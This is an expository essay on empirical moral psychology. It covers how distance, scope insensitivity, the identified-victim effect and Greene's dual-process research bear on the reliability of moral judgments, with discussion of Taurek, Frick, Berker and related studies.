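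Social closeness is another possible explanation. Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2021), in *Biased benevolence*, found that when physical distance was the same, people's moral judgments about helping still depended on how socially close the recipients were. If a critic replaced physical distance with social distance in the argument, the moral premise would be much harder to defend, because many people believe that they owe more to their friends and relatives.

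Experiments with actual donations have had mixed results. *The kindness of strangers* (Konow, Kühl and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which donors and recipients were in the same city, no more than two miles apart. In both, people gave less to recipients who were further away. In a third experiment, with distances from 6 to 6,000 miles, distance had no significant overall effect. Donors gave more to people they thought were in greater need, which seems to have helped hide any effect of distance. A survey then identified eight considerations that could influence giving over long distances, some by increasing it and others by reducing it. These experiments measured generosity, and someone can give less to distant people without believing that she owes them less. But they suggest that comparing a neighbour with a foreigner is a poor way to isolate the effect of distance.

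Distance may also influence judgments about harming people. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes research in which greater perceived distance made people more likely to choose the utilitarian option, even when the action was the same. This does not support Singer's argument, which is about a duty to give aid.

The evidence that distance alone explains the verdicts on Singer's two children is therefore weak. But Singer could reply that he doesn't need it, because he can challenge people to name a relevant difference between the children. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, makes a similar point about Greene's claim that people condemn all incest because of an emotional response that evolved to prevent genetic disease. Lott argues that the origin of the response doesn't matter if there are good grounds for condemning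 a harmless case, and that without such grounds people should probably stop condemning it, whatever the origin. By the same reasoning, a good reason to treat the distant child differently would justify doing so, whatever caused the different verdicts.

The experiments are still useful against someone who cannot name a relevant difference between two cases but trusts that there is one because the verdicts feel so different. Greene describes this response as the thought that there must be some good explanation for having an obligation in one case and not in the other. Someone who responds this way is using the verdicts as evidence of a reason she has yet to find, and she loses that evidence if an experiment shows that an irrelevant feature produced the contrast.

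She could still discover a relevant difference later. Showing that D is irrelevant proves that the correct verdicts on two cases are the same only if D is the only difference between them. A learner should therefore require matching verdicts only for pairs that differ in nothing else that could matter. For other pairs, such as the pond and the famine, the learner should only become less confident that the distinction is justified.

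### How to describe the difference

Even when an experimenter has found the factor that explains why two verdicts differ, whether it seems relevant may depend on how a critic describes it. Kumar and May discuss someone who approves of affirmative action for Black people but not for white people. The difference sounds irrelevant if it is described as "skin colour", but the person is more likely to be responding to the groups' different histories of mistreatment, or to the discrimination they are likely to face, and these could well justify different policies.

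Singer once claimed that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only in the last two centuries. The age of a method seems irrelevant in the abstract, but Kumar and May reply that the older way might be refusing to share scarce food and the newer one an advanced form of torture. They warn that it is too easy to redescribe a relevant difference so that it looks irrelevant.

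Experiments can separate features that normally occur together. To test whether support for affirmative action depends on skin colour, a researcher could ask about a white minority with a history of mistreatment and a darker-skinned group without one. If people support it for the first group but not the second, their judgments are following the history rather than skin colour. Nagel and Waldmann's work on distance uses the same approach. If a learner skipped this step and people said that skin colour should not affect hiring, it might wrongly record their support for affirmative action as an error.

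### Sensitivity and reasons

Kumar and May say that a critic should describe the factor from the individual's own perspective. The philosopher Dustin Locke, in a reply to Greene, draws a distinction that helps explain why. A judgment can be sensitive to a factor, meaning that it changes when the factor changes, even if the person doesn't treat that factor as a reason. Locke argues that Greene's experiments have at best shown that judgments are sensitive to factors people consider irrelevant, which isn't enough to undermine those judgments. He argues that they would be undermined if cognitive science showed that people treat those factors as reasons.

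Suppose Ann and Ben both deny that they have a duty to help the victims of a distant typhoon. Ann thinks she owes them nothing because they are far away. Ben assumes that money sent that far is unlikely to reach anyone, and thinks he has no duty to waste it. Distance affects both judgments, but only Ann treats it as a reason in itself. If Ben's assumption is true, his reason is a good one. If it is false, he needs better information about the relief effort rather than an argument about the moral importance of distance. Other people may be sensitive to distance without drawing any inference from it. Konow and colleagues propose that distance reduces moral salience, which is how important it seems to take moral action, and their experiments gave this qualified support.

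If two cases are alike in every relevant respect, different verdicts on them cannot both be right, whatever the reasons behind them. Knowing those reasons can help a learner decide which verdict to change. Suppose distance is morally irrelevant, but Ann thinks she has a duty to help nearby victims and not distant ones. If she accepts the duty to nearby victims because they are in need, and makes an exception for distant ones, only her verdict on the distant victims depends on distance. If she recognises no general duty to people in need, but thinks nearness creates one, only her verdict on the nearby victims depends on distance. A researcher could try to tell these apart by describing victims in need without saying where they are, and asking Ann whether she ought to help. Asking her to explain her verdicts would be less reliable, since the reasons people consciously endorse may be rationalisations.

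## Insensitivity to numbers and the pull of the identified victim

A judgment can be faulty because it ignores something that matters or responds to something that doesn't. Most people would agree that a disaster that kills 20,000 people is worse than one that kills 2,000, but their concern often grows much less than the number of victims does. This is scope insensitivity, which means valuing or caring about a harm or benefit with little regard for how many individuals it affects. People may also give more help to an identified person than to unidentified people in the same need, which is called the identified-victim effect.

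Psychologists often present both patterns as plain errors. Calling them errors assumes, in the first case, that numbers matter morally and, in the second, that whether a victim is identified does not. Some philosophers reject these premises, although both sound obvious.

### Paying to save birds

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity came out of a legal dispute. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Exxon faced claims for damage to places and animals that most Americans would never see. Economists price such damage by contingent valuation, which means asking people how much they would pay to prevent it. Exxon funded research into whether the answers are accurate.

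Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They explained that migratory birds were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that the government could make the owners cover the ponds with nets, which would raise the price of oil products and most other goods. Three groups read that about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died in the ponds each year. Everyone then stated the most their household would pay each year to prevent these deaths. After the researchers removed protest responses, extreme amounts and answers without a number, the average amounts were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in all three groups. Amounts proportional to the number of birds would have risen from $80 to $8,000.

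Answers varied widely within each group, so the study could have missed a modest difference between groups, but hardly a hundredfold one. The wording may have encouraged people to overlook the numbers, because it also gave the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent", depending on the version, of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route. Someone who went by the percentages would have seen a small loss in every case.

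The dollar amounts also probably did not measure anything definite. In a companion survey about oil spills, 34% of people asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year said yes, but only 3% of people asked to name their own figure named $1,000 or more.

### Larger responses in other surveys

Economists describe how payments respond to quantity with a scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which payment rises when the quantity rises by 1%. If the elasticity *e* is constant, then

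payment = *k* × *N*^*e*,

where *N* is the number of individuals and *k* is a constant. An elasticity of 0 means that numbers make no difference, and an elasticity of 1 means that payment is proportional to them. The averages in the bird survey imply an elasticity of about 0.02 between 2,000 and 200,000 birds.

Other surveys have found larger responses, but still far from proportional ones. Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues found that people in the UK would pay 29% more for a road-safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries, an elasticity of about 0.23. Chung (2025) presented programmes that would protect 20% or 50% of the Amazon rainforest, and found elasticities of 0.576 with video and 0.588 with virtual reality. At those elasticities, people would pay roughly 70% more to protect two and a half times the area.

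Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, counts more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different quantities, and argues that careful survey design can generally avoid complete insensitivity. He also disputes a famous example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson estimated from Kahneman's own graph that they would pay 50% more, which is a real difference but a modest one for a whole province of lakes.

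Economists disagree about how strong the response should be. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, complain that the usual test shows only whether a response is statistically significant, and that most studies provide no way to judge whether it is large enough. They singled out one study for showing too small an effect. The researchers who ran it replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that the critics had misinterpreted it. Some economists accept any elasticity clearly above 0, while others have proposed a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. These standards are for judging whether a survey has measured people's preferences plausibly, and plausible preferences can still be morally mistaken.

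### Why the numbers make so little difference

One psychological explanation is that people judge by a prototype, a mental picture of a typical case. In the bird survey, they may have pictured an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and offered an amount that matched how the picture made them feel. The picture is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. If people answered this way, they left out the number of birds, which most of them would probably accept as relevant.

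Other explanations suggest that the respondents may be answering reasonably. A household that sets aside a fixed sum for good causes might offer all of it to save 2,000 birds and have nothing left to offer for more. Respondents may also doubt what the researchers tell them. Someone who doesn't believe the nets would save 200,000 birds could reasonably offer much less than that number would seem to call for.

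Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, reviewed 13 explanations and tested several of them on a survey of 1,400 Norwegians. Each person considered a tax to prevent an oil spill of one of four sizes in the Lofoten islands. Estimated payments rose steadily from 1,086 kroner a year for a small spill to 1,869 for a very large one, an elasticity of 0.27. The survey told people that a spill was certain within ten years unless the government took new precautions, but it also asked how likely they thought each size of spill was. When the researchers allowed for these beliefs, the elasticity rose to 0.41. When they instead allowed for people who said they were offering what their household usually gave to charity, or that they would pay for any good environmental purpose, it rose to 0.38. Disbelief and charity budgets seem to explain part of the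 insensitivity, but even the higher figure is well below 1.

People may also find it hard to judge a number with nothing to compare it to. Few of the shoppers in Atlanta probably knew whether 20,000 was a lot of birds to lose in oil ponds. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study that people who are shopping can normally compare alternatives, but each of these respondents saw only one number. He cites a study by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato in which people responded more to quantity when they could choose among several options.

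When people see several numbers together, they usually take them into account, though not always in the right way. Kahneman and the psychologist Ilana Ritov told people about population declines of different sizes in different animals, and asked how much of a $40 contribution they would spend on restoring each population. People gave more for appealing species and more for larger declines, but the two effects added together. If people cared more about each dolphin than about each member of a less popular species, then, other things being equal, a larger decline should have made a bigger difference for dolphins. They seem to have added the size of the decline to the species' appeal when they should have multiplied the two.

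A learner can get useful evidence by asking for such comparisons. If a woman says that saving 200,000 birds is much more important than saving 2,000, she has accepted that numbers matter. A critic can then use this as the relevance premise against the answers she gives when asked about each number separately.

### One child or millions

The standard experiment on identified victims involves a seven-year-old girl from Mali called Rokia. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some saw a picture of Rokia and read that she faced severe hunger or even starvation. Others read statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. In the first study, which had 121 participants,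 people who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 from those who read the statistics.

Half of the participants first read a short lesson saying that people typically react more strongly to specific people in need than to statistics. These participants gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson almost removed the inconsistency by making people less generous to Rokia, without making them noticeably more generous to anyone else. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story had a similar effect in a later study. People gave $2.38 when they saw only her story, $1.43 when they saw it with the statistics, and $1.14 when they saw only the statistics.

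The donors' extra knowledge is not a good reason to treat their smaller gifts as more accurate. In another of these studies, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby", even though the arithmetic gave them no information about hunger. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so their results cannot show whether people give too much to identified victims or too little to others.

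Rokia's story differs from the statistics in many ways. She has a name and a face, she is only one person, and a few dollars might seem to do more for her than for three million children. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested a much weaker form of identification. They asked for donations to Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for families in need, and told some people that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". Nobody learned which family it was, but people gave more when told it had already been selected.

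Tehila Kogut and Ritov varied identification and number separately in appeals for money to treat either one sick child or a group of eight. People felt more distress and gave more for a single child with a name and a face than for eight identified children, although treating all eight required the same total sum. They also gave more for the identified child than for unidentified victims, whether one or several. In another experiment, people who could give to the child, the group or both gave similar amounts to each, but gave less on average than people who saw only one appeal.

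This may partly be because people respond to the proportion of people they can help. Small (2010) notes that people value saving a single life much less when the population at risk is large, and someone who saves the only child in an appeal has saved everyone in it. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* calls valuing a life less in a larger population a mistake, because knowing about people we cannot help is no reason to do less for those we can.

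The identified-victim effect may be much smaller than these experiments suggest. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, so identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation. The effect was larger for a photograph of a single child in poverty. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) reanalysed the same results and found signs that researchers had mainly published positive results. It also repeated two of the Rokia studies with about 1,000 people and found practically no difference between donations to Rokia and donations in response to the statistics. These donations were hypothetical, so real money might still produce an effect. But if people offer about as much for one child as for millions, they are insensitive to scope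 even if they have no special concern for the identified child.

### Gifts and verdicts

Like the gifts to people near and far, these payments are not moral judgments. The picture of Rokia may have moved donors to do more of what they already thought was good. If they had no duty to give the money away, they may also have thought they were free to choose who received it.

In the first Rokia study, the experimenters also asked participants to rate how far they felt a moral responsibility to help and how appropriate it was to give. These ratings did not differ significantly between participants who saw Rokia and those who saw statistics, even though their gifts did. With roughly 30 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. Still, it is better evidence that identification makes people more willing to give than that it changes what they think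 is right. A learner that treated gifts as moral judgments might wrongly conclude that people think Rokia's hunger matters more than other children's.

The philosopher Theron Pummer argues in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) that it can be wrong to give to a charity that does much less good than another, even if the donor could permissibly have kept the money. His argument applies most clearly when the donor can help more people at no extra cost, such as by treating eight children instead of one for the same sum.

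Charities may also have good reason to use a picture of one child. Small and colleagues suggest that identified victims may attract money that people would otherwise have kept, so total aid could fall if the effect disappeared. But this doesn't show that the child in the picture has a stronger claim than other children.

### Do the numbers count?

The usual argument that numbers matter starts from the equal importance of each life. If one person's death is a serious loss, a second person's death is another equally serious loss, so two deaths are worse than one. Another argument is based on what people would want if they didn't know which position they would be in. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or five others, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one alone. A rule of saving the larger group gives each person a five in six chance of survival, while tossing a coin gives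 each a one in two chance, so all six would have reason to prefer the rule.

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek denied that numbers count in this way. He imagines owning a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. If the drug belonged to David, he could permissibly use it to save himself. Taurek takes this to show that David has no duty to regard the five deaths as a worse outcome than his own, and he doesn't see why another owner of the drug should have that duty. If the five died, no one person would lose more than one life. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, though he might simply give David the drug if he knew and liked him. Even if all six would have chosen a rule of saving the larger group before knowing who would be in it, David can reply that he never agreed to that gamble.

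Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed a reply that does not add up losses. When a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, it seems fair to toss a coin. Now suppose that a third stranger is in danger beside one of them, so that the rescuer can save either that pair or the other stranger. If she still tosses a coin, she acts just as she would have without the third person, and he can complain that his life has made no difference. Michael Otsuka objects that this argument implicitly relies on addition, since the third person's claim favours saving the pair only in combination with his neighbour's. Most philosophers think that the rescuer should save the pair, but they disagree about why.

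Taurek's view would support some scope insensitivity. If nobody has to make a certain sacrifice to save one individual, he can deny that anyone has to make it to save many, because none of the many would lose more than the one would. Someone who held this view about birds could consistently offer $80 whether the nets would save 2,000 or 200,000. But there is no sign that the shoppers in Atlanta held such a theory, and anyone who thinks the larger number is more important when she sees both has rejected it. Taurek's view also gives no reason to prefer one sick stranger to eight others, since he would give them all an equal chance.

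### Identified people and people at risk

The best-developed defence of giving priority to identified people comes from contractualism. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People raise objections to a principle on their own behalf, and many small objections do not add up to a large one.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends a form of the theory on which the strength of a person's objection depends on her prospects at the time of the decision. Suppose a health service can either cure one child who will otherwise die, or vaccinate 100,000 children and reduce each one's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The vaccine would save ten lives on average. But the sick child has by far the strongest objection, because she will die if the service chooses the vaccine, while each of the others would lose only a tiny chance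 of survival if it chooses the cure. Frick regards this as one moral consideration among others, so it could be outweighed when enough additional lives are at stake. In *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a volume edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, he discusses how it bears on whether to fund treatment for people who already have HIV or prevention that might save more lives.

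Other contractualists, including Scanlon in his original statement of the theory, do not discount people's objections in this way. If the health service cures the sick child, about ten of the 100,000 will die when they could have lived. Each will lose as much as the child would have lost. Not knowing in advance who they will be looks like a poor reason to give their deaths less weight.

Whichever side is right, Frick's argument does not justify giving more to Rokia. The children in the statistics were already starving, many of them in as much danger as she was, rather than healthy with a small risk of hunger. The donors just didn't know their names. The argument fits the Habitat for Humanity experiment better. Before the charity chooses a family, each candidate has a small chance of getting the house, but afterwards one family stands to gain the whole benefit. So the weaker form of identification,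 with no name or picture, may be easier to defend than the photographs charities actually use. A learner that recorded only whether a victim was "identified" would miss this difference.

### No concern for numbers, or less than proportional concern

Anyone who thinks that numbers matter at all should object to an elasticity of 0, which means that people are no more concerned about 200,000 deaths than about 2,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, payments rise more slowly than the number of victims, which can be reasonable because each further dollar is harder to spare and few households could pay $8,000 a year to protect birds. The objection to 0.5 is stronger when people are judging how bad an outcome is, since their budgets don't limit those judgments.

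Each additional bird could matter less when there are already many, if what matters is the survival of the species or the flock. This would justify a response to the survey's numbers that is much less than proportional only if the value of each bird fell steeply within the group that a particular programme happens to save. Suppose instead that the value of the birds on the migration route is the square root of their number. Taking 2,000 birds from a population of 8.5 million reduces this value by about 0.34, and taking 200,000 reduces it by about 34.5. The larger loss is still about 100 times as bad, because both are small compared with the whole population.

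This kind of valuation is inconsistent. Suppose an official values every rescue programme at the square root of the number of people it saves. She gives a value of 10 to a programme that saves 100 people, but a combined value of about 14 to two programmes that save 50 each. If a ministry merges the two, the same people survive at the same cost, yet she values the rescue less. The merger changes only how the rescue is organised, so a critic can object to the drop in value without deciding how much each life should count.

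## Greene's argument against some judgments about rights and duties

Joshua Greene has made the best-known attempt to use psychology against a whole class of moral judgments. He targets what he calls characteristically deontological judgments, which are easiest to justify by appealing to rights and duties, such as the judgment that it is wrong to push the man in Footbridge. Characteristically consequentialist judgments are easiest to justify by weighing costs and benefits impartially, such as the judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley in Switch. The labels apply whatever a person's reasons are, so Greene would call this judgment about Switch characteristically consequentialist even if it came from a philosopher who believes in rights.

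Greene thinks that people should often distrust their deontological judgments and that the same evidence doesn't count against their consequentialist ones. To show this, he needs evidence that the two kinds of judgment have different causes and an argument that the causes of deontological judgments are a worse guide to right and wrong.

### The dual-process theory

According to Greene's dual-process theory, deontological judgments come mainly from automatic emotional responses, and consequentialist judgments mainly from controlled, conscious reasoning. Someone who reads Footbridge can work out that five deaths are worse than one, but she also feels alarm at the thought of pushing the man, and this alarm usually leads her to judge that pushing him is wrong. Turning a trolley causes much less alarm, so she relies on the calculation and judges that turning it is acceptable.

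Greene and his colleagues tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses the oxygen in blood to estimate how active different parts of the brain are. The scans are too noisy to compare only two stories, so the researchers sorted many dilemmas into two types. They called a dilemma "personal" if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from diverting an existing threat. In the first study, published in 2001, two groups of nine people read between 53 and 61 dilemmas in the scanner, including some about non-moral choices, and judged whether each proposed action was "appropriate". Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that neuroscientists associate with emotion, such as the medial prefrontal cortex, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning, such as the dorsolateral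 prefrontal cortex.

The two sets of stories differed in many ways, so this comparison could not show that the brain activity was connected to people's verdicts. A second study, published in 2004, added 32 people and compared different answers to difficult personal dilemmas. People who approved of the harmful action had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, as the theory predicts. But they also had more activity in the posterior cingulate, an area associated with emotion. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker points out that this second result is awkward for a theory that ties emotion to deontological judgments. Greene has suggested that emotions work like a currency in consequentialist judgments and like an alarm in deontological ones, but Berker replies that the only evidence for this contrast is how the cases feel to Greene.

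The theory also seemed to predict how quickly people would answer. Anyone who approves of pushing the man has to overcome the alarm, so she should take longer than someone who disapproves. In the 2001 study, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of personal harms and 5.0 seconds to disapprove. But Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference came from the choice of dilemmas. In one, an architect considers pushing his boss off a building because the boss is unpleasant. Almost everyone quickly rejected actions like this, which brought down the average time for disapproval.

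Suppose, for example, that 100 people all reject the action in an easy case after three seconds, then split evenly over a hard case that takes everyone seven seconds. Approvals take seven seconds on average and rejections take 4.3, even though approving the action in the hard case takes no longer than rejecting it. When McGuire and colleagues looked only at dilemmas that involved a real conflict, the difference between approval and rejection times in the 2001 data disappeared.

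In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepts that the response times do not support his theory, but argues that a 2008 experiment does. Participants judged difficult dilemmas, sometimes while doing another demanding mental task. The extra task slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones, as one would expect if only consequentialist answers required effort. But it did not make consequentialist answers less common. Greene and his colleagues suggested that people had worked to overcome the interference. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that this makes sense only if people knew in advance that they wanted to reach a consequentialist answer.

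Studies of brain damage provide some of the strongest evidence that emotion contributes to deontological judgments. Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that, in difficult personal dilemmas, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, made about five times as many consequentialist judgments as other people. Other researchers point out that the damage extended into an area involved in reasoning, so the study can't isolate the effect of emotion. Berker adds that it would be strange to advise people to judge more like these patients, since many people with such damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

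### Personal force

Greene's definition of a personal dilemma did not last. Frances Kamm had described a case in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable will save them, but it will also swing the turntable into a bystander and crush him. This fits the definition of personal harm, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. The dilemmas in the scanning studies also had problems. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify them, a majority agreed that there was a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 26% of the personal dilemmas.

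Greene conceded that the definition was wrong. In 2009 he and his colleagues proposed that people respond to personal force, which is force produced by the agent's own muscles that acts directly on the victim. They gave separate groups four versions of Footbridge and asked whether it was morally acceptable to kill the man to save the five. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, reports the results:

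| How the agent makes the man fall | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him with bare hands | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor, using a switch next to him | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor, using a switch somewhere else | 63% |

Neither touching the man nor being near him made a significant difference, but people were almost twice as likely to approve when the agent used a switch instead of pushing him. The doctrine of double effect can't explain this difference, because the agent uses the man's body to stop the trolley in all four versions.

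Berker objects that the participants may not have been judging the same story. Those who were unsure that killing the man would save the five were more likely to condemn it. Greene replies that the researchers measured these doubts, and that adjusting for them reduced the difference between ratings of Switch and Footbridge by only about 10%. Berker also mentions versions that the researchers did not test, such as making the man jump by threatening him with a knife. If people condemned the threat as much as the push, personal force would be only one of the things they object to.

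Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiments in 45 countries and published the results in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022). Personal force affected people's judgments in all three cultural clusters they studied (Western, Eastern and Southern). The effect is therefore not limited to American participants, but this does not show that the judgments are correct, because people in many cultures can make the same mistake.

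It is less clear whether force has this effect by itself. The 2009 paper concluded that force interacts with intention, so people object especially to harm that the agent both intends and inflicts by personal force. Bago and colleagues found this interaction in the United States and other Western countries, but their evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive.

The interaction matters because a factor can be unimportant by itself but important in combination with another. For example, making a remark in public isn't wrong, but a public insult is worse than a private one. Similarly, a defender of the usual verdicts could say that using a person to stop a trolley is especially bad if it involves physically overpowering him. Greene therefore needs the premise that force is irrelevant even when the agent intends the harm. This premise is still plausible, because the man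 who falls through the trapdoor and the man pushed with a pole both die, and the agent uses them for the same purpose.

### Berker's four worries

Berker first rejects three tempting arguments against deontological judgments. One can't dismiss these judgments just because they are emotional, since emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters. One also can't assume that they come from unreliable rules of thumb. Psychologists can identify such rules in reasoning about probability because they know the right answers, but in ethics the right answers are what is in dispute. An appeal to evolution fails too, because evolution presumably also shaped the capacities behind consequentialist judgments.

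He thinks Greene has a better argument, which in slightly simplified form runs:

- P1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to the factors that make a dilemma personal.
- P2. The factors that make a dilemma personal are morally irrelevant.
- C1. So the emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to morally irrelevant factors.
- C2. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force.

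Berker has four worries about the argument. He doubts P1 because cases such as Kamm's turntable show that people do not condemn every personal harm, and nobody has fully described the features that lead to deontological judgments. He also suspects that P2 will look less plausible once someone does. It sounds obvious that harming someone "up close" is no worse than harming him from a distance, but much less obvious that creating a new threat to someone is no worse than diverting an existing one, a distinction included in the original definition of a personal dilemma.

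Even if both premises are true, C2 doesn't follow. Deontologists can argue that consequentialist judgments are just as faulty, because they ignore things that matter, such as the fact that the person who dies and the people who benefit are separate individuals. Greene would have to show that these things don't matter, and moral philosophers were already arguing about whether they do.

Berker's most serious worry is that the argument doesn't need the neuroscience. It would be just as strong if the word "emotional" were deleted from P1 and C1, or if a single mental faculty produced both kinds of judgment. The argument depends on which features the judgments respond to and whether those features matter morally. Berker allows that brain scans may suggest which features to test. For example, if a brain area that distinguishes intended from unintended actions in non-moral tasks is active when people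 consider certain dilemmas, researchers could test whether intention affects people's verdicts on those dilemmas. But once researchers know that it does, the scan doesn't help show whether it should.

In his 2010 notes, Greene agrees that his argument doesn't need brain scans, which are only one source of evidence for a psychological theory. He also weakens C2, saying only that the evidence casts doubt on the reliability of deontological judgments. But he maintains that science can contribute to an argument that also needs a moral premise. The table above shows why he is right, and why Berker's objection, which succeeds against the scans, fails against the 2009 experiment. Only an experiment could have revealed that replacing a pole with a trapdoor would almost double the rate of approval, and without that finding the premise that force is irrelevant would not count against anyone's judgment.

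### The direct route

In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) distinguishes two ways psychology can bear on ethics. He calls the simpler one the direct route and illustrates it with juries in death-penalty cases. Research shows that the defendant's race influences these juries' decisions. It ought not to, so at least some of the decisions are bad.

This argument only applies a value that most people already hold, so Greene adds one about incest to challenge people's values. In his example, Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, fell in love as adults and have made sure that they won't have children. Greene thinks the risk of genetic disease explains people's revulsion at incest. That risk is absent here, so he argues that people should not treat their revulsion as a reason in itself to condemn the couple.

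For the trolley cases, the direct route is to argue that people's judgments are somewhat unreliable because personal force influences them even though it is irrelevant. The philosopher Michael Dale and the psychologist Bertram Gawronski accept this argument, but they point out in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (2022) that it doesn't identify which judgments are at fault. Greene himself asks whether people are oversensitive to force in Footbridge or undersensitive to its absence in Switch.

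The experiment cannot settle this, because two different explanations would produce the percentages in the table. Perhaps the thought of pushing someone causes a panic that makes people ignore the five other lives. If so, they should approve of all four versions of Footbridge. Or perhaps it makes them realise that they would be killing a man, which is easy to overlook when they only have to use a switch. In that case, they should condemn all four.

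The irrelevance of force also does not imply that Switch and Footbridge should receive the same verdict. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect can consistently approve of turning the trolley and condemn both the push and the trapdoor.

### The indirect route

Greene's indirect route is meant to show which judgments are at fault. It starts from his Central Tension Principle, the dual-process theory's claim that automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological judgments and conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and usually work well, but the manufacturer designed them for familiar kinds of photograph, so a photographer who tries something new has to adjust the camera by hand.

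His other main premise is the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, that people should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning when they face unfamiliar moral problems. By "unfamiliar", he means that people have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of the problem. Automatic responses have to be shaped by trial and error, so it would be a miracle if they worked well without the relevant experience. Greene suggests that a problem is likely to be unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the non-moral facts. He thinks the trolley cases, global poverty and climate change are all unfamiliar problems. He concludes that people should give less weight to deontological intuitions about such problems.

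The No Cognitive Miracles Principle is plausible, but it is hard to know when it applies, because a response can work well in a new situation that shares the features it depends on. People easily follow the movement of a ball in a cartoon, although cartoons are a recent invention. *Cognitive Miracles*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, argues that if we know little about how our fast moral processes work, we can't know which problems are unfamiliar to them. Footbridge, for example, involves a recent invention and a bizarre story, but people have been pushing one another off high places for a very long time.

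Disagreement is an even less reliable sign that a problem is unfamiliar. Societies have punished murderers for thousands of years, yet people who agree about the effects of the death penalty still disagree about whether it is right. Greene could reply that disagreement is a reason to distrust intuitions even when a problem is old. But philosophers who reason carefully and at length also disagree about whether only consequences matter, so disagreement would be a reason to distrust conscious reasoning too.

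Even on an unfamiliar problem, reasoning has to start from some view of what matters. Greene says everyone thinks it is better to produce better consequences if all else is equal. Deontologists agree, but they think rights also matter. To conclude that the man should be pushed, a person has to assume that rights do not matter in this case, or that the five lives outweigh them. The fact that she reached the conclusion by conscious reasoning does not make this assumption more likely to be true.

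Greene's best response is that consequentialism and deontology depend on intuitions to different degrees. In his view, consequentialism makes sense in the abstract, and the main objection to it is that it has shocking implications in particular cases. If the shock is unreliable, this objection is weaker. Deontologists, by contrast, derive their principles from their reactions to particular cases. Greene calls much of their reasoning rationalisation because they adjust their principles to fit conclusions they have already reached by intuition.

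Greene's evidence is that the order in which philosophers judged cases affected whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, as if they were adjusting the principle to fit their verdicts. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not reproduce this effect, so it is weak evidence about how philosophers reason.

Lott points out that Greene used to mean something else by rationalisation. Greene's earlier example was a woman called Alice who says she likes men for their wit and kindness, but in fact likes every man over six feet four and no others. Deontologists would resemble Alice if they cited the wrongness of using people as means to justify their verdicts, but personal force alone explained those verdicts. Greene now accepts that people's verdicts also depend on whether the agent harms the victim as a means or as a side effect. Many deontologists say they are drawing this distinction, so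 they are not like Alice.

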